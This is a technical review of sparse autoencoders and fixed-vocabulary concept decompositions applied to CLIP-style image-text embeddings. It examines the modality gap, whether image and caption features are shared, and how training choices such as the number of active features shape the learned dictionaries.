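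Real embeddings may not meet the conditions of these theorems. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee for randomly drawn data requires $k+1$ samples of every possible combination of $k$ directions. For 4,096 directions with 20 active, that is about $10^{55}$ samples, but Papadimitriou and colleagues had 600,000. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer samples may be enough. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer combinations have to occur, but their result requires many more samples of each.

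Overlap between directions is harder to assess. Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition exactly if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, but checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, point to a simpler guarantee by Donoho and Elad (2003). If $\mu$ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions, a code is certain to be the sparsest possible if it has fewer than

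$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active features. Even the most evenly spread set of 4,096 directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions has a $\mu$ of at least 0.041, so the guarantee stops at 12 active features. For a dictionary with near-duplicates like the caption features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found, whose average cosine was 0.96, it stops at one. Codes can still be unique beyond these limits, but this guarantee no longer applies.

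The theorems also assume that the data are sparse, apart from a small error. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the reconstruction error, as long as that error stays below a limit on every sample. The limit depends on the true dictionary, which nobody knows for CLIP, so the limit is unknown too. BatchTopK with about 20 active features fails to reconstruct more than a fifth of the variance.

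Finally, the dictionary needs a maximum size. Without one, 600,000 directions could rebuild 600,000 embeddings exactly with one active feature each, and the dictionary would just be a copy of the data. If the allowed size is larger than the true one, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee the recovery of only some of the true directions, and of none if the excess is too large. Papadimitriou and colleagues chose 4,096 directions before training, and nothing in their study shows that this is the right number.

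### The wrong number of active features

The number of active features can affect which features an autoencoder learns, though it is usually treated as a matter of preference between better accuracy and simpler explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, which were directions at right angles in a 100-dimensional space, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 11 active features recovered all 50 directions. When limited to 5, it learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together.

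These mixtures reconstructed the inputs with less error than the true directions did. With 5 active features, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built by hand from the true directions had an error of 4.88. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct dictionary but set the number of active features to 1.8 when the true average was 2, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct one.

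In one case from their proof, feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs the other 20%. The autoencoder has two directions but can use only one at a time. If these are the true feature directions, it misses feature 2 whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.4. Mixing some of feature 2 into the first direction lowers the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one direction for "feature 1 alone" and one for "both together" would have no error. The split dictionary in the banana example combines features in the same way. If the model really has a banana direction and a modality offset, an autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time fuses them into "banana in a photograph" and "banana in a caption".

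In the proof, features mix if they sometimes occur together, but in the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix. This is probably because the trained autoencoders had a constant term, which can supply the average of whatever the code leaves out, while the autoencoder in the proof had none. Papadimitriou and colleagues' decoder also lacks a constant term, so mixing could be more widespread there than the experiments suggest, unless near-constant features supply that average instead.

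These results weaken the usual argument for choosing one autoencoder over another, that it is more accurate. If Papadimitriou and colleagues' comparison allowed too few active features, BatchTopK's slight lead in accuracy could be a sign of more mixing. Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, but many directions in the experiments were still correct. Training that started with 20 active features and decreased to 11 found the correct dictionary, while training that started with 2 and increased to 11 did not fully recover.

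To find a suitable number of active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the average cosine between pairs of directions, ignoring sign. Mixing the same feature into many directions makes them more alike, and in the artificial data the average was lowest at the true number. In two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply below about 200 active features, and simple classifiers trained on the features also did best near 200. Most public autoencoders they looked at used fewer than 100. The 200 figure doesn't apply to CLIP, whose embeddings have about a quarter as many dimensions as those models' activations. The measure could be used on CLIP, but the modality gap would complicate it because near-constant caption features raise the average cosine whatever the number of active features.

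### What each type of autoencoder assumes

The sparsity step also restricts what a feature can respond to. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each type of autoencoder by the region of space in which one of its features is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

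A TopK feature is active only if it scores among the $k$ highest, so its region depends on the competing features. The regions are wedges that widen away from the origin, so TopK can handle some concepts that no single flat boundary separates, as long as they differ in angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of active features, which suits data in which all concepts take up the same number of dimensions. But language models appear to store the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Hindupur and colleagues tested the three types on artificial data and real model activations, and found that each missed concepts that broke its assumptions. They designed a fourth type, SpaDE, to handle both difficulties, and it recovered some of the missing concepts.

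TopK's fixed number of active features is a particular worry for joint embeddings, because a photograph usually shows more than its caption mentions. The same $k$ may be too small for photographs and too large for captions. BatchTopK allows photographs to have more active features than captions. After training, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all features, a common way to run BatchTopK on individual inputs. Each feature is then active on one side of a flat boundary, as in JumpReLU.

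ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK represent each concept as a direction whose strength can grow without limit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that represent concepts as points. These methods reconstruct each embedding as a weighted average of a few points, so the reconstruction can't lie outside the region those points enclose. An accurate reconstruction with either approach doesn't show that the model stores concepts that way.

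### Dictionaries made of words

Another way to deal with the choice between dictionaries is to fix the dictionary in advance. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turned each into a direction. SpLiCE then describes an image as a sparse sum of these directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the objective for an image embedding $a$ as

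$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\ \|a - D_{\text{CLIP}}^{\top} c\|^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$$

where $D_{\text{CLIP}}^{\top}$ holds the word directions as columns, $c$ is the list of word strengths and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on their sum. SpLiCE also keeps the strengths from going below zero. Only $c$ is free, so every feature has a name from the start. The list of words for an image still need not be unique. Bhalla and colleagues removed words until no two had a cosine above 0.9, but at a cosine near 0.9, Donoho and Elad's guarantee covers only one active word.

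The modality gap is an obstacle because the word directions are in the text region and the image embeddings are elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words. In the banana example with many concepts, this subtraction removes the offsets and leaves the photograph and the caption in nearly the same place, so one shared direction describes both. SpLiCE assumes that images and text share meaning directions once the offsets are gone, so its word lists can't be used as evidence that they do.

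Bhalla and colleagues tested a related assumption, that CLIP's embeddings are additive. They pasted two pictures into one image and tried to rebuild its embedding as a weighted sum of the two originals' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, as expected. But on ImageNet pictures, the sum had an average cosine of 0.76 with the real embedding, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. For joined captions, the cosine was higher, at 0.88.

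Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's reconstructions classified images nearly as well as CLIP's own embeddings, even though the cosine similarity between the two was low. They concluded that SpLiCE keeps the meaning of the embeddings and loses other information. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) later measured a larger gap, with 42.9% accuracy on ImageNet for SpLiCE and 61.9% for the original embeddings. The sparsity settings may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

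Peirone and colleagues' own method, GRACE, also uses a fixed list of words, but it gives up on rebuilding each vector exactly. It scores every word by its cosine with the image, and a small trained network turns down the irrelevant ones. The remaining scores become weights that add up to one. The reconstruction $\tilde{z}_i$ is the weighted average of the word directions after a learned rotation, so GRACE treats concepts as points. The main part of its loss, for images with embeddings $z_i$, is

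$$\sum_i -\log \frac{\exp(\tilde z_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\tilde z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)} \;+\; \|\tilde Z \tilde Z^{\top} - Z Z^{\top}\|^2$$

where the rows of $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ are the original and rebuilt embeddings, scaled to length one. The fraction makes each reconstruction closer to its own image than to other images. The other term compares two tables of cosines and is zero when the rebuilt images are exactly as similar to one another as the originals were. Further terms encourage sparse weights and similar weights for images in the same category.

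This objective changes which reconstructions count as good. In the example with $n$ concepts, suppose a method replaces every photograph with the vector of its caption. By squared error, this reconstruction is poor, since the error is 80% of the squared length. But photographs of different things have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and so do their captions, so the similarity term is zero. Each caption vector is also closest to its own photograph, with a cosine of 0.6 compared with −0.2 for other photographs. The replacement is therefore nearly perfect under GRACE's objective. The modality gap adds almost nothing to the loss, and a single direction per concept is enough without any offset.

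Peirone and colleagues measured 48.0% accuracy for GRACE on ImageNet. GRACE scored 60.2% for preserving the original embeddings' predictions, compared with 51.3% for SpLiCE. By this measure, GRACE describes the embeddings better, but its word lists still leave out much of what CLIP uses to classify images.

The learned rotation is also a compromise. In tests on video, Peirone and colleagues compared it with leaving the word directions unchanged and with allowing any linear change. Allowing any linear change preserved the model's predictions best (79.9%, against 77.9% for the rotation and 67.1% for unchanged directions). Unchanged directions agreed best with human judgements of which videos are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.54, against 0.51 for the rotation and 0.48 for any linear change.

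Using a fixed list of words also leaves open which words to include. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE with 18,490 concepts from ImageNet captions and again with the 15,000 from SpLiCE's source. Accuracy on ImageNet was 48.0% and 47.4%, respectively. They present this as robustness, which is true for classification, but it also means that a good score doesn't single out one vocabulary. The words chosen for an image need careful interpretation for the same reason. For oscilloscopes, the most active concepts included "ultrasound", "heartbeat" and "casio g". These may be real associations in CLIP, or just the nearest words on the list.

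## Can shared image-and-text features describe the embeddings as well?

Since 2025, several groups have trained sparse autoencoders that share more features between images and captions than the split dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues do. One design changes only how the autoencoder selects features. Others also train the autoencoder to give an image and its caption similar codes, which makes their results harder to interpret.

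### Choosing features one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a sparse autoencoder around matching pursuit. A TopK autoencoder scores every feature against the whole embedding in one step. Matching pursuit works through a residual $r$, the part of the embedding it has yet to explain, which at the start is the whole embedding. At each step it picks the direction $d_j$ that best fits the residual, records the dot product as that feature's strength, and subtracts the feature's contribution:

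$$r^{(t+1)} = r^{(t)} - \big(d_j \cdot r^{(t)}\big)\, d_j$$

The new residual is at a right angle to the direction just chosen, and the error can't grow from one step to the next.

A variant of the banana example shows why this could favour shared features. Suppose the modality offset is larger, so that a photograph of a banana is at (1, 2) and its caption is at (1, −2). The dictionary has an image offset (0, 1), a caption offset (0, −1) and two tilted banana directions, (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1). For the photograph, a one-step encoder gives the two banana directions scores of 1.195 and 0.795. The scores are reversed for the caption, so if only one banana direction can be active, the first fires for the photograph and the second for the caption. Matching pursuit picks the offset first and subtracts it, which leaves (1, 0) for both the photograph and the caption. The two banana directions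 then have equal scores, and a single untilted direction, (1, 0), would fit better than either.

Costa and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that early steps account for what is specific to a modality and later steps capture what images and captions share. This requires the offset to be large enough for matching pursuit to pick it first. In the original example, with the photograph at (1, 0.5), matching pursuit can still use the split dictionary and finish in one step. CLIP's offset is fairly large. The average cosine between its image embeddings implies that the centre of the image cloud is about 0.69 from the origin.

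Costa and colleagues trained their autoencoder on COCO embeddings with five active features per input and no information about which caption belonged to which image. In CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, the modality scores of TopK and BatchTopK features clustered near 0 and 1. The scores of matching-pursuit features were spread much more evenly, with many near 0.5. The paper shows this in histograms but doesn't report how much of the total energy the shared features account for.

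That omission matters because Dhimoïla and colleagues found that shared features contributed relatively little in a plain matching-pursuit dictionary for CLIP. Feature pairs that include a shared feature supplied about 25% of its bridge total, compared with 49% for BatchTopK and 66% for TopK. These dictionaries came from different data and had 20 active features instead of five, which may explain part of the disagreement. But even when a dictionary has many shared features, most of the matching can evidently still come from the other features.

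### A theorem about split dictionaries

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a mathematical argument that a split dictionary can always be improved. They call a dictionary modality-split if an image and a caption never have an active feature in common. Their theorem concerns $n$ matched pairs of embeddings, each of length one, and makes two assumptions:

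- Every matched pair has a dot product above some positive number $c$.
- A modality-split dictionary of $p$ directions rebuilds all $2n$ embeddings exactly, with at most $K$ active features each and no negative strengths.

Some dictionary of $p + n$ directions then also rebuilds every embedding exactly, with at most $K + 1$ active features per embedding, and its two codes for every matched pair overlap.

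The proof deals with one pair at a time. Let $z^x$ and $z^y$ be the codes of an image $x$ and its caption $y$. Their dot product is a sum over pairs of active features:

$$x \cdot y = \sum_{i,j} z^x_i\, z^y_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) > c$$

If every $d_i \cdot d_j$ were very small, the sum could not exceed $c$. At least one image feature $i$ and one caption feature $j$ must therefore satisfy

$$d_i \cdot d_j \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|z^x\|_1\,\|z^y\|_1}$$

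where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the strengths in a code. The next step splits $d_j$ into a part along $d_i$ and a part at a right angle to it, whose direction is $\tilde d$:

$$d_j = (d_i \cdot d_j)\, d_i + \sqrt{1 - (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}\;\tilde d$$

Adding $\tilde d$ to the dictionary lets the caption use $d_i$ and $\tilde d$ instead of $d_j$. The caption then has one more active feature and shares $d_i$ with its image. Repeating this for all $n$ pairs adds at most $n$ directions to the dictionary.

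In the original banana example, the photograph and caption directions have a cosine of 0.6. The construction keeps the photograph's direction and adds one at a right angle to it, so the caption becomes 0.6 of "banana in a photograph" plus 0.8 of the new direction. The two codes now share a feature, but that feature still contains the image offset. The construction does not recover the direction (1, 0), which stands for bananas in general.

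The construction also adds one direction to the dictionary for each image-caption pair. Kaushik and colleagues' own CLIP dictionaries have 8,192 directions, so applying it to only 10,000 pairs would more than double their size. A dictionary allowed to grow this much could just as well store a copy of every image. The guaranteed overlap may also be tiny. If an image and its caption each have 32 equally strong features, the theorem guarantees a dot product between their codes of only $c/1024$.

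A more basic problem is that the proof uses nothing about the pairs except their positive dot product. Mismatched pairs often have one too, as the pictures of construction hazards did with the wrong descriptions, and the same method would give them overlapping codes. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough dictionary need not be split, but it doesn't show that images and captions share concepts. Evidence for shared concepts has to come from trained dictionaries of ordinary size.

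### The group-sparse autoencoder

Kaushik and colleagues trained such dictionaries by adding a term to the usual reconstruction error. For an image code $z$ and the code $w$ of its caption, the group-sparse loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z, w) = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the image and the caption each have one feature with strength 1, the loss is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when the feature is the same and 2 when the features differ. Sharing a feature therefore lowers this loss, and training favours sharing whenever the reduction outweighs any increase in reconstruction error.

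Training also uses random masking. At each step, the autoencoder switches off a random 20% of the features before it selects the strongest 32. It switches off the same features for an image and its caption, so both codes must draw on the same remaining ones. Masking also causes rarely used features to be selected more often, which reduces the number that never fire.

To test the result, they classified images by comparing each image's code with the code of a text for each category. With a fully split dictionary this would be impossible, because every comparison would give zero. On ImageNet, codes from a standard TopK autoencoder for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP reached an accuracy of 0.303. The group-sparse loss raised this to 0.354, and adding masking raised it to 0.373. CLIP's own embeddings reach 0.686, so the improved codes still lose nearly half of the model's accuracy.

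The improvement held in all nine tested combinations of dictionary size and number of active features. In those runs, the standard autoencoder's accuracy was 0.276 with the largest dictionary and 16 active features, and 0.357 with the smallest dictionary and 64 active features. We would expect this direction from the banana example, since fewer directions and more active features both favour a shared dictionary. However, more active features also make the codes more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

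The group-sparse loss encourages overlapping codes, which this test rewards, so the higher accuracy is partly expected. Kaushik and colleagues also measured whether the images and captions that activate each feature are similar in meaning, using a different CLIP model. More features scored well with the group-sparse loss than without it. Some of this increase also reflects more sharing, because any feature that never fires for both modalities scores zero, but the result suggests that the shared features are not arbitrary pairings.

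Some of the gains may come from another change. The standard autoencoder subtracts the same learned constant from every embedding, while the group-sparse version subtracts one constant from image embeddings and another from caption embeddings. Like SpLiCE's subtraction of averages, this could remove the modality offsets, and much of the split with them, even without a group-sparse loss. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the separate constants on their own.

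They also don't report the reconstruction error, which is needed to judge whether the shared features describe the embeddings as accurately. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that losses of this kind can merge directions that really differ. They found that the group-sparse loss raised reconstruction error on COCO from 0.090 to 0.105 for CLIP ViT-B/32.

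The standard dictionaries were less split by modality than the theorem assumes. On 10,000 pairs from COCO, 5,364 of the 8,192 standard features fired at least once for each modality, and the group-sparse loss with masking raised this to 6,909. But a feature can meet this criterion even if nearly all its energy comes from images, so the count can be consistent with Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that single-modality features have most of the energy.

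### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. If feature $k$ represents a concept that images and captions have in common, its energy, here the average squared strength, should be the same in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2]$$

They call this Iso-Energy. It is a reasonable guide, though real captions can violate it. Many photographs show the sky but have captions that don't mention it, so a good "sky" feature could have more energy in images than in captions.

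Their aligned autoencoder uses matching pursuit with an extra term in the loss. For a batch of $b$ matched pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} \cos\big(z^I_n,\, z^T_n\big)$$

where $z^I_n$ is the code of image $n$ and $z^T_n$ is the code of its caption. Training lowers the loss by making the two codes of each pair more alike.

The loss depends on more than equal energy. It doesn't reward a feature that fires on 1% of images and 1% of captions but never on both halves of a pair, even though that feature satisfies the equal-energy assumption. Dhimoïla and colleagues correctly say that the assumption doesn't require individual images and captions to match, but the loss does use the matching.

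The weight $\beta$ must be in a narrow range. Below about $10^{-4}$, the extra term had almost no effect on CLIP's dictionary, and above $10^{-3}$, some features became active on every input. Such features make all codes alike, so they lower the loss without linking any image to its own caption. The researchers chose a weight of about $10^{-4}$.

### A check on artificial data

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether the aligned autoencoder recovers the right dictionary or merely a more shared one. They built two datasets of artificial embeddings from known directions, with similarities that resemble CLIP's. Each shared concept had practically the same direction in both modalities in the first dataset, and clearly different image and text directions in the second. To measure recovery, they matched each learned feature to a true one and averaged the cosine between their activity patterns, so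 perfect recovery would score 1.

| Artificial data | Standard | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction in both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different directions | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All four autoencoders had an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. On the data with shared directions, the standard autoencoder therefore rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly, but it used largely the wrong features and wrongly learned single-modality ones. This is direct evidence that the method can cause a split between modalities. On the other dataset, which had no shared features, the alignment loss reassuringly didn't create any.

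A score of 0.52 is still far from full recovery, even though both autoencoders had the true number of features and the true number of active ones, which nobody knows for CLIP. The experiments also covered only two cases. The loss might be most likely to merge features wrongly in an untested case, where directions are similar but not identical, with a cosine of 0.7 for example.

### Results on six models

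Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained plain and aligned matching-pursuit autoencoders on a million image–caption pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They took the embeddings from two sizes of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP 2. As before, they counted a feature as shared if images supplied between 5% and 95% of its energy.

Their main test removes every single-modality feature from the codes and rebuilds the embeddings from what is left. They then measure recall, the proportion of images and captions whose true partner is the closest match among 256 candidates. Each table cell gives the plain autoencoder's figure, then the aligned one's. The shares of the bridge total follow from the ratios in the paper.

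| Model | Squared error | Bridge total involving shared features | Recall lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.141 → 0.163 | 25% → 81% | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.207 → 0.213 | 61% → 80% | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.246 → 0.257 | 80% → 94% | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.244 → 0.253 | 90% → 94% | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.212 → 0.214 | 58% → 69% | 0.023 → 0.006 |
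| SigLIP 2 | 0.115 → 0.115 | 42% → 60% | 0.007 → −0.006 |

From these results, Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features "carry the entire cross-modal alignment signal" and that single-modality features fully explain the modality gap. Results for the larger CLIP model and both OpenCLIP models come close to supporting the first conclusion, but those for CLIP ViT-B/32 do not. Its recall falls by 0.125, from about 0.88 to 0.76, so the removed features must contain some of the information that links images to captions.

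Raw bridge scores include an amount that is the same for matched and mismatched pairs. This may explain why SigLIP 2 appears to contradict the first conclusion too, with 40% of its bridge total still between single-modality features. Features that supply the image and caption offsets could account for much of that 40% without affecting which caption is the closest match. The recall test is the better guide here, although SigLIP 2 is a weak case for it because even the original embeddings had a recall of only 0.36 on LAION.

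Removal lowered recall more on COCO, by 0.03 to 0.10 depending on the model. But zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed for CLIP ViT-B/32 (from 0.350 to 0.340) and rose slightly for the other five models. This may be because sorting pictures into 1,000 categories needs less detail than telling apart 256 everyday scenes.

### What removal does to the modality gap

The conclusion about the modality gap has good support. In CLIP ViT-B/32, removing the single-modality features reduced the distance between the average image and the average caption from 0.72 to 0.04. The paper's matching-pursuit algorithm allows negative strengths, so one direction could be positive for images and negative for captions and still count as shared, because energy is squared. But if such features were important, most of the gap would have remained.

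Subtracting each modality's average, as SpLiCE does, is a much simpler way to bring the averages together than removing single-modality features. In CLIP ViT-B/32, subtraction kept recall at 0.90, compared with 0.76 after removal. But the image and caption embeddings were still distributed differently. A classifier that used only each embedding's distance to nearby images distinguished images from captions with 99% accuracy after subtraction and 63% after removal, where chance is 50%. Single-modality features therefore contain more than a constant offset for each modality. "Fully explain" is still slightly too strong, because the classifier stays above chance even after these features are removed.

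Examples in the paper's gallery suggest that some shared features represent beaches, ships, butterflies and trousers. One image-only feature responds to badly cropped pictures, and one text-only feature responds to lists of people's names. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the other modality. However, the gallery also has an image-only feature for covers and a text-only feature for cover art, which may represent a single concept that remained split between the modalities.

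Dhimoïla and colleagues also used the shared features to edit search queries. In FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs, the task is to find a garment from a picture of a similar one and a text such as "is lighter and blue". The usual method adds the text embedding to the image embedding. Adding only the text's shared features worked slightly better for every model, with average recall rising from 0.794 to 0.812 for SigLIP and from 0.681 to 0.683 for CLIP ViT-B/32. These queries also looked more like real image embeddings. The results show that the text-only features contribute little to this task.

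### Did training create the sharing?

The group-sparse and alignment losses both favor similar codes for matched pairs, so an increase in shared features is partly a result of the training objective. How much this matters depends on the claim being made.

The reason for looking for a shared dictionary matters least for the claim that it describes the embeddings, because a description can be accurate whatever prompted the search. In five of the six models, the aligned autoencoder's squared error was less than 5% higher than the plain one's, and in CLIP ViT-B/32 it was 16% higher. The increases were small partly because Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that kept the loss of $R^2$ below 0.05. But that rule didn't determine how much sharing they would get within the limit, and they got a great deal for CLIP ViT-B/32.

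Training on matched pairs is a bigger problem for the claim that CLIP itself represents concepts in a shared way. An encoder with thousands of features might learn to give matched inputs the same features in a way that has little to do with how the embeddings are built. It is unlikely to have memorised the pairs, since the dictionaries trained on LAION also worked on COCO and ImageNet, and Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on unseen pairs. Neither paper includes a control that trains with each image matched to a random caption, which would show how much sharing the loss produces even when the pairs are unrelated.

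The best answer to the objection comes from autoencoders trained without information about which images and texts were paired. Dhimoïla and colleagues also removed the single-modality features from ordinary TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/32, and recall fell by only 0.05, less than half the loss with their own aligned autoencoder. These dictionaries were less accurate to begin with, so they may have had less recall to lose. Still, shared features appear able to support most of the matching between images and text even when training doesn't encourage them.

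Weaker evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal layers of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images and text as input and writes text. They encouraged features to cover whole regions of an image but used no training term that linked images to captions. Agreement between what features meant in images and in text rose by about 3% on average, as judged by another language model. The effect is small and may not carry over to dual encoders.

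The TopK and BatchTopK result also helps to reconcile the findings of Dhimoïla and colleagues with those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found nearly all the energy in single-modality features. Energy measures how much a feature contributes to rebuilding an embedding, which can be very different from how much it contributes to matching images with captions. For example, the features that supply the centre of the caption cloud add about the same amount to an image's similarity with every caption, so removing them barely changes which caption ranks first.

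Shared features can describe these embeddings almost as accurately as features split into separate image and text sets, and they preserve most of the matching between images and captions. The split is therefore weaker evidence that the model has separate concepts for images and text, but the success of an aligned dictionary doesn't prove that the model's concepts are shared.

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also train their autoencoder, *VL-SAE*, so that images and texts with similar meanings activate the same features. Unlike the other autoencoders, it has one decoder for images and another for text, so each feature has two directions, one for each modality. An image and its caption can therefore have the same code even if the model represents their common concept in two different directions.

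## Does a concept have the same direction in images and in text?

A dictionary of shared features gives each concept one direction for both modalities. Lee and colleagues, in a paper released in June 2026 and revised that November, argue that vision-language models don't represent concepts this way. They say "surfboard" has one direction in image embeddings and another in text embeddings, so an autoencoder that learns a separate feature for each describes the model correctly. Based on their measurements, the directions probably do differ by more than random error in the estimates can explain, but what the difference consists of is less clear.

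### One concept, two directions

Lee and colleagues model an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\, \psi_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and the unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions in images and in text. Each concept has the same strength in an image as in its caption. Each is absent with a probability close to 1, independently of the others. A shared dictionary is the special case in which $\phi_i = \psi_i$ for every concept. The paper calls any difference between the two directions cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

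This model leaves out captions that mention less than the image shows and a constant offset for each modality, both of which matter in practice. An offset would act like a concept that is always present, but the model assumes that concepts are rare. Without these two factors, the model can only explain a mismatch between the image and text embeddings as a difference in direction.

Lee and colleagues prove that if matched pairs have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have two directions, because if all the directions agreed, a pair's embeddings $x$ and $y$ would be the same vector. This result is weaker than it sounds, since no real dual encoder gives a photograph and its caption identical embeddings. It would hold even for a model whose image and caption embeddings differed only by a constant offset, so the case for different directions depends on the measurements.

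### How far apart the directions are

To estimate the directions, Lee and colleagues trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at a time. For every combination of an image feature and a text feature, they calculated the correlation between the two features' strengths across matched image-text pairs. If two rare features are active equally often and always with the same strength, a correlation of 0.67 means that each is active on about two-thirds of the pairs where the other is. They then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions, which is 1 minus their cosine. The distance is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles.

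They did this for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP (a CLIP-style model from Meta), using COCO embeddings. Feature pairs with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near zero distance. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Across 65 of COCO's labelled object categories, the mean distance was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

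An autoencoder only estimates a concept's direction, and a second training run gives a somewhat different estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two autoencoders per modality from different random starting points and compared feature pairs whose correlation was at least 0.6.

| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image, two training runs | 0.168 |
| Text and text, two training runs | 0.170 |
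| Image and text | 0.560 |
| Image and text, both among the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image and text, both among the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

The same-modality distances allow a rough correction for random error. If the errors of different runs are independent, the cosine of 0.83 between two image runs is the product of each run's cosine with the true direction, so each of those cosines is about 0.91. The same holds for text. The measured image–text cosine of 0.44 is then 0.83 times the true one, so the true cosine is about 0.53 and the true distance about 0.47. Random error would account for only 0.09 of the measured image–text distance of 0.56.

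But the same-modality comparison is easier than the cross-modal one. Two image autoencoders receive the same embedding, so features that activate together will tend to point the same way, whereas an image and its caption are different inputs with different content. A fairer baseline would correlate text features across two captions of the same photograph, which COCO provides.

The last two rows of the table show that features that return reliably on retraining have much closer image and text directions, with a distance of 0.27 for the most stable group, though this group makes up only 4.2% of the pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest why some concepts might really be better aligned. Contrastive training raises the dot product of matched pairs, and in their model a concept contributes to it in proportion to its mean squared strength, so training pushes harder to align prominent concepts. Papadimitriou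 and colleagues found that stable features do tend to be high-energy ones. Alternatively, less stable features may be poor estimates in ways the correction above doesn't capture, in which case 0.56 exaggerates the typical distance.

### Offsets and mixtures

A constant offset between image and text embeddings could also make the measured directions differ more. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted each modality's average before training. Their autoencoders have bias terms, but unless these include a decoder bias, every image feature's direction may contain a little of the average image embedding.

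The CLIP figures in *Mind the Gap* can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If every concept has the same direction in both modalities and the eight active features contribute equally to the centre, the distance between matched image and text features is about 0.07 with exact reconstruction and about 0.11 with a squared reconstruction error of 0.2. A constant offset would then explain at most roughly a fifth of the measured distance of 0.511, although features that contributed more than an equal share would be further apart.

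A more serious possibility is that the features are mixtures of the kind Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when too few could be active. Eight active features are few for a photograph of an everyday scene. Pictures of baseball nearly always show grass and uniforms, which captions rarely mention. An image feature for baseball could therefore include part of the direction for grass and differ from the text feature, even if baseball itself had one direction in CLIP. Retraining would probably repeat this error, so the same-modality comparison would not reveal it. Repeating the measurement with 32 or 64 active features would be a simple check.

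### Why reconstruction alone keeps the directions apart

If the directions differ, Lee and colleagues can explain the modality split without assuming that the autoencoder failed. Their proof applies in the limit where concepts are extremely rare, so almost every embedding that contains any concept contains exactly one. With $n$ concepts, these embeddings lie along $2n$ lines, one for each image direction and one for each text direction.

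The autoencoder in the proof can use only one feature at a time, so it can rebuild an embedding exactly only if a feature points along that embedding's line. With at least $2n$ features, it can have one for every line, and the remaining error becomes negligible. A single "surfboard" feature could not match both surfboard lines, however close they were, so two features give a lower squared error even though they have the same meaning.

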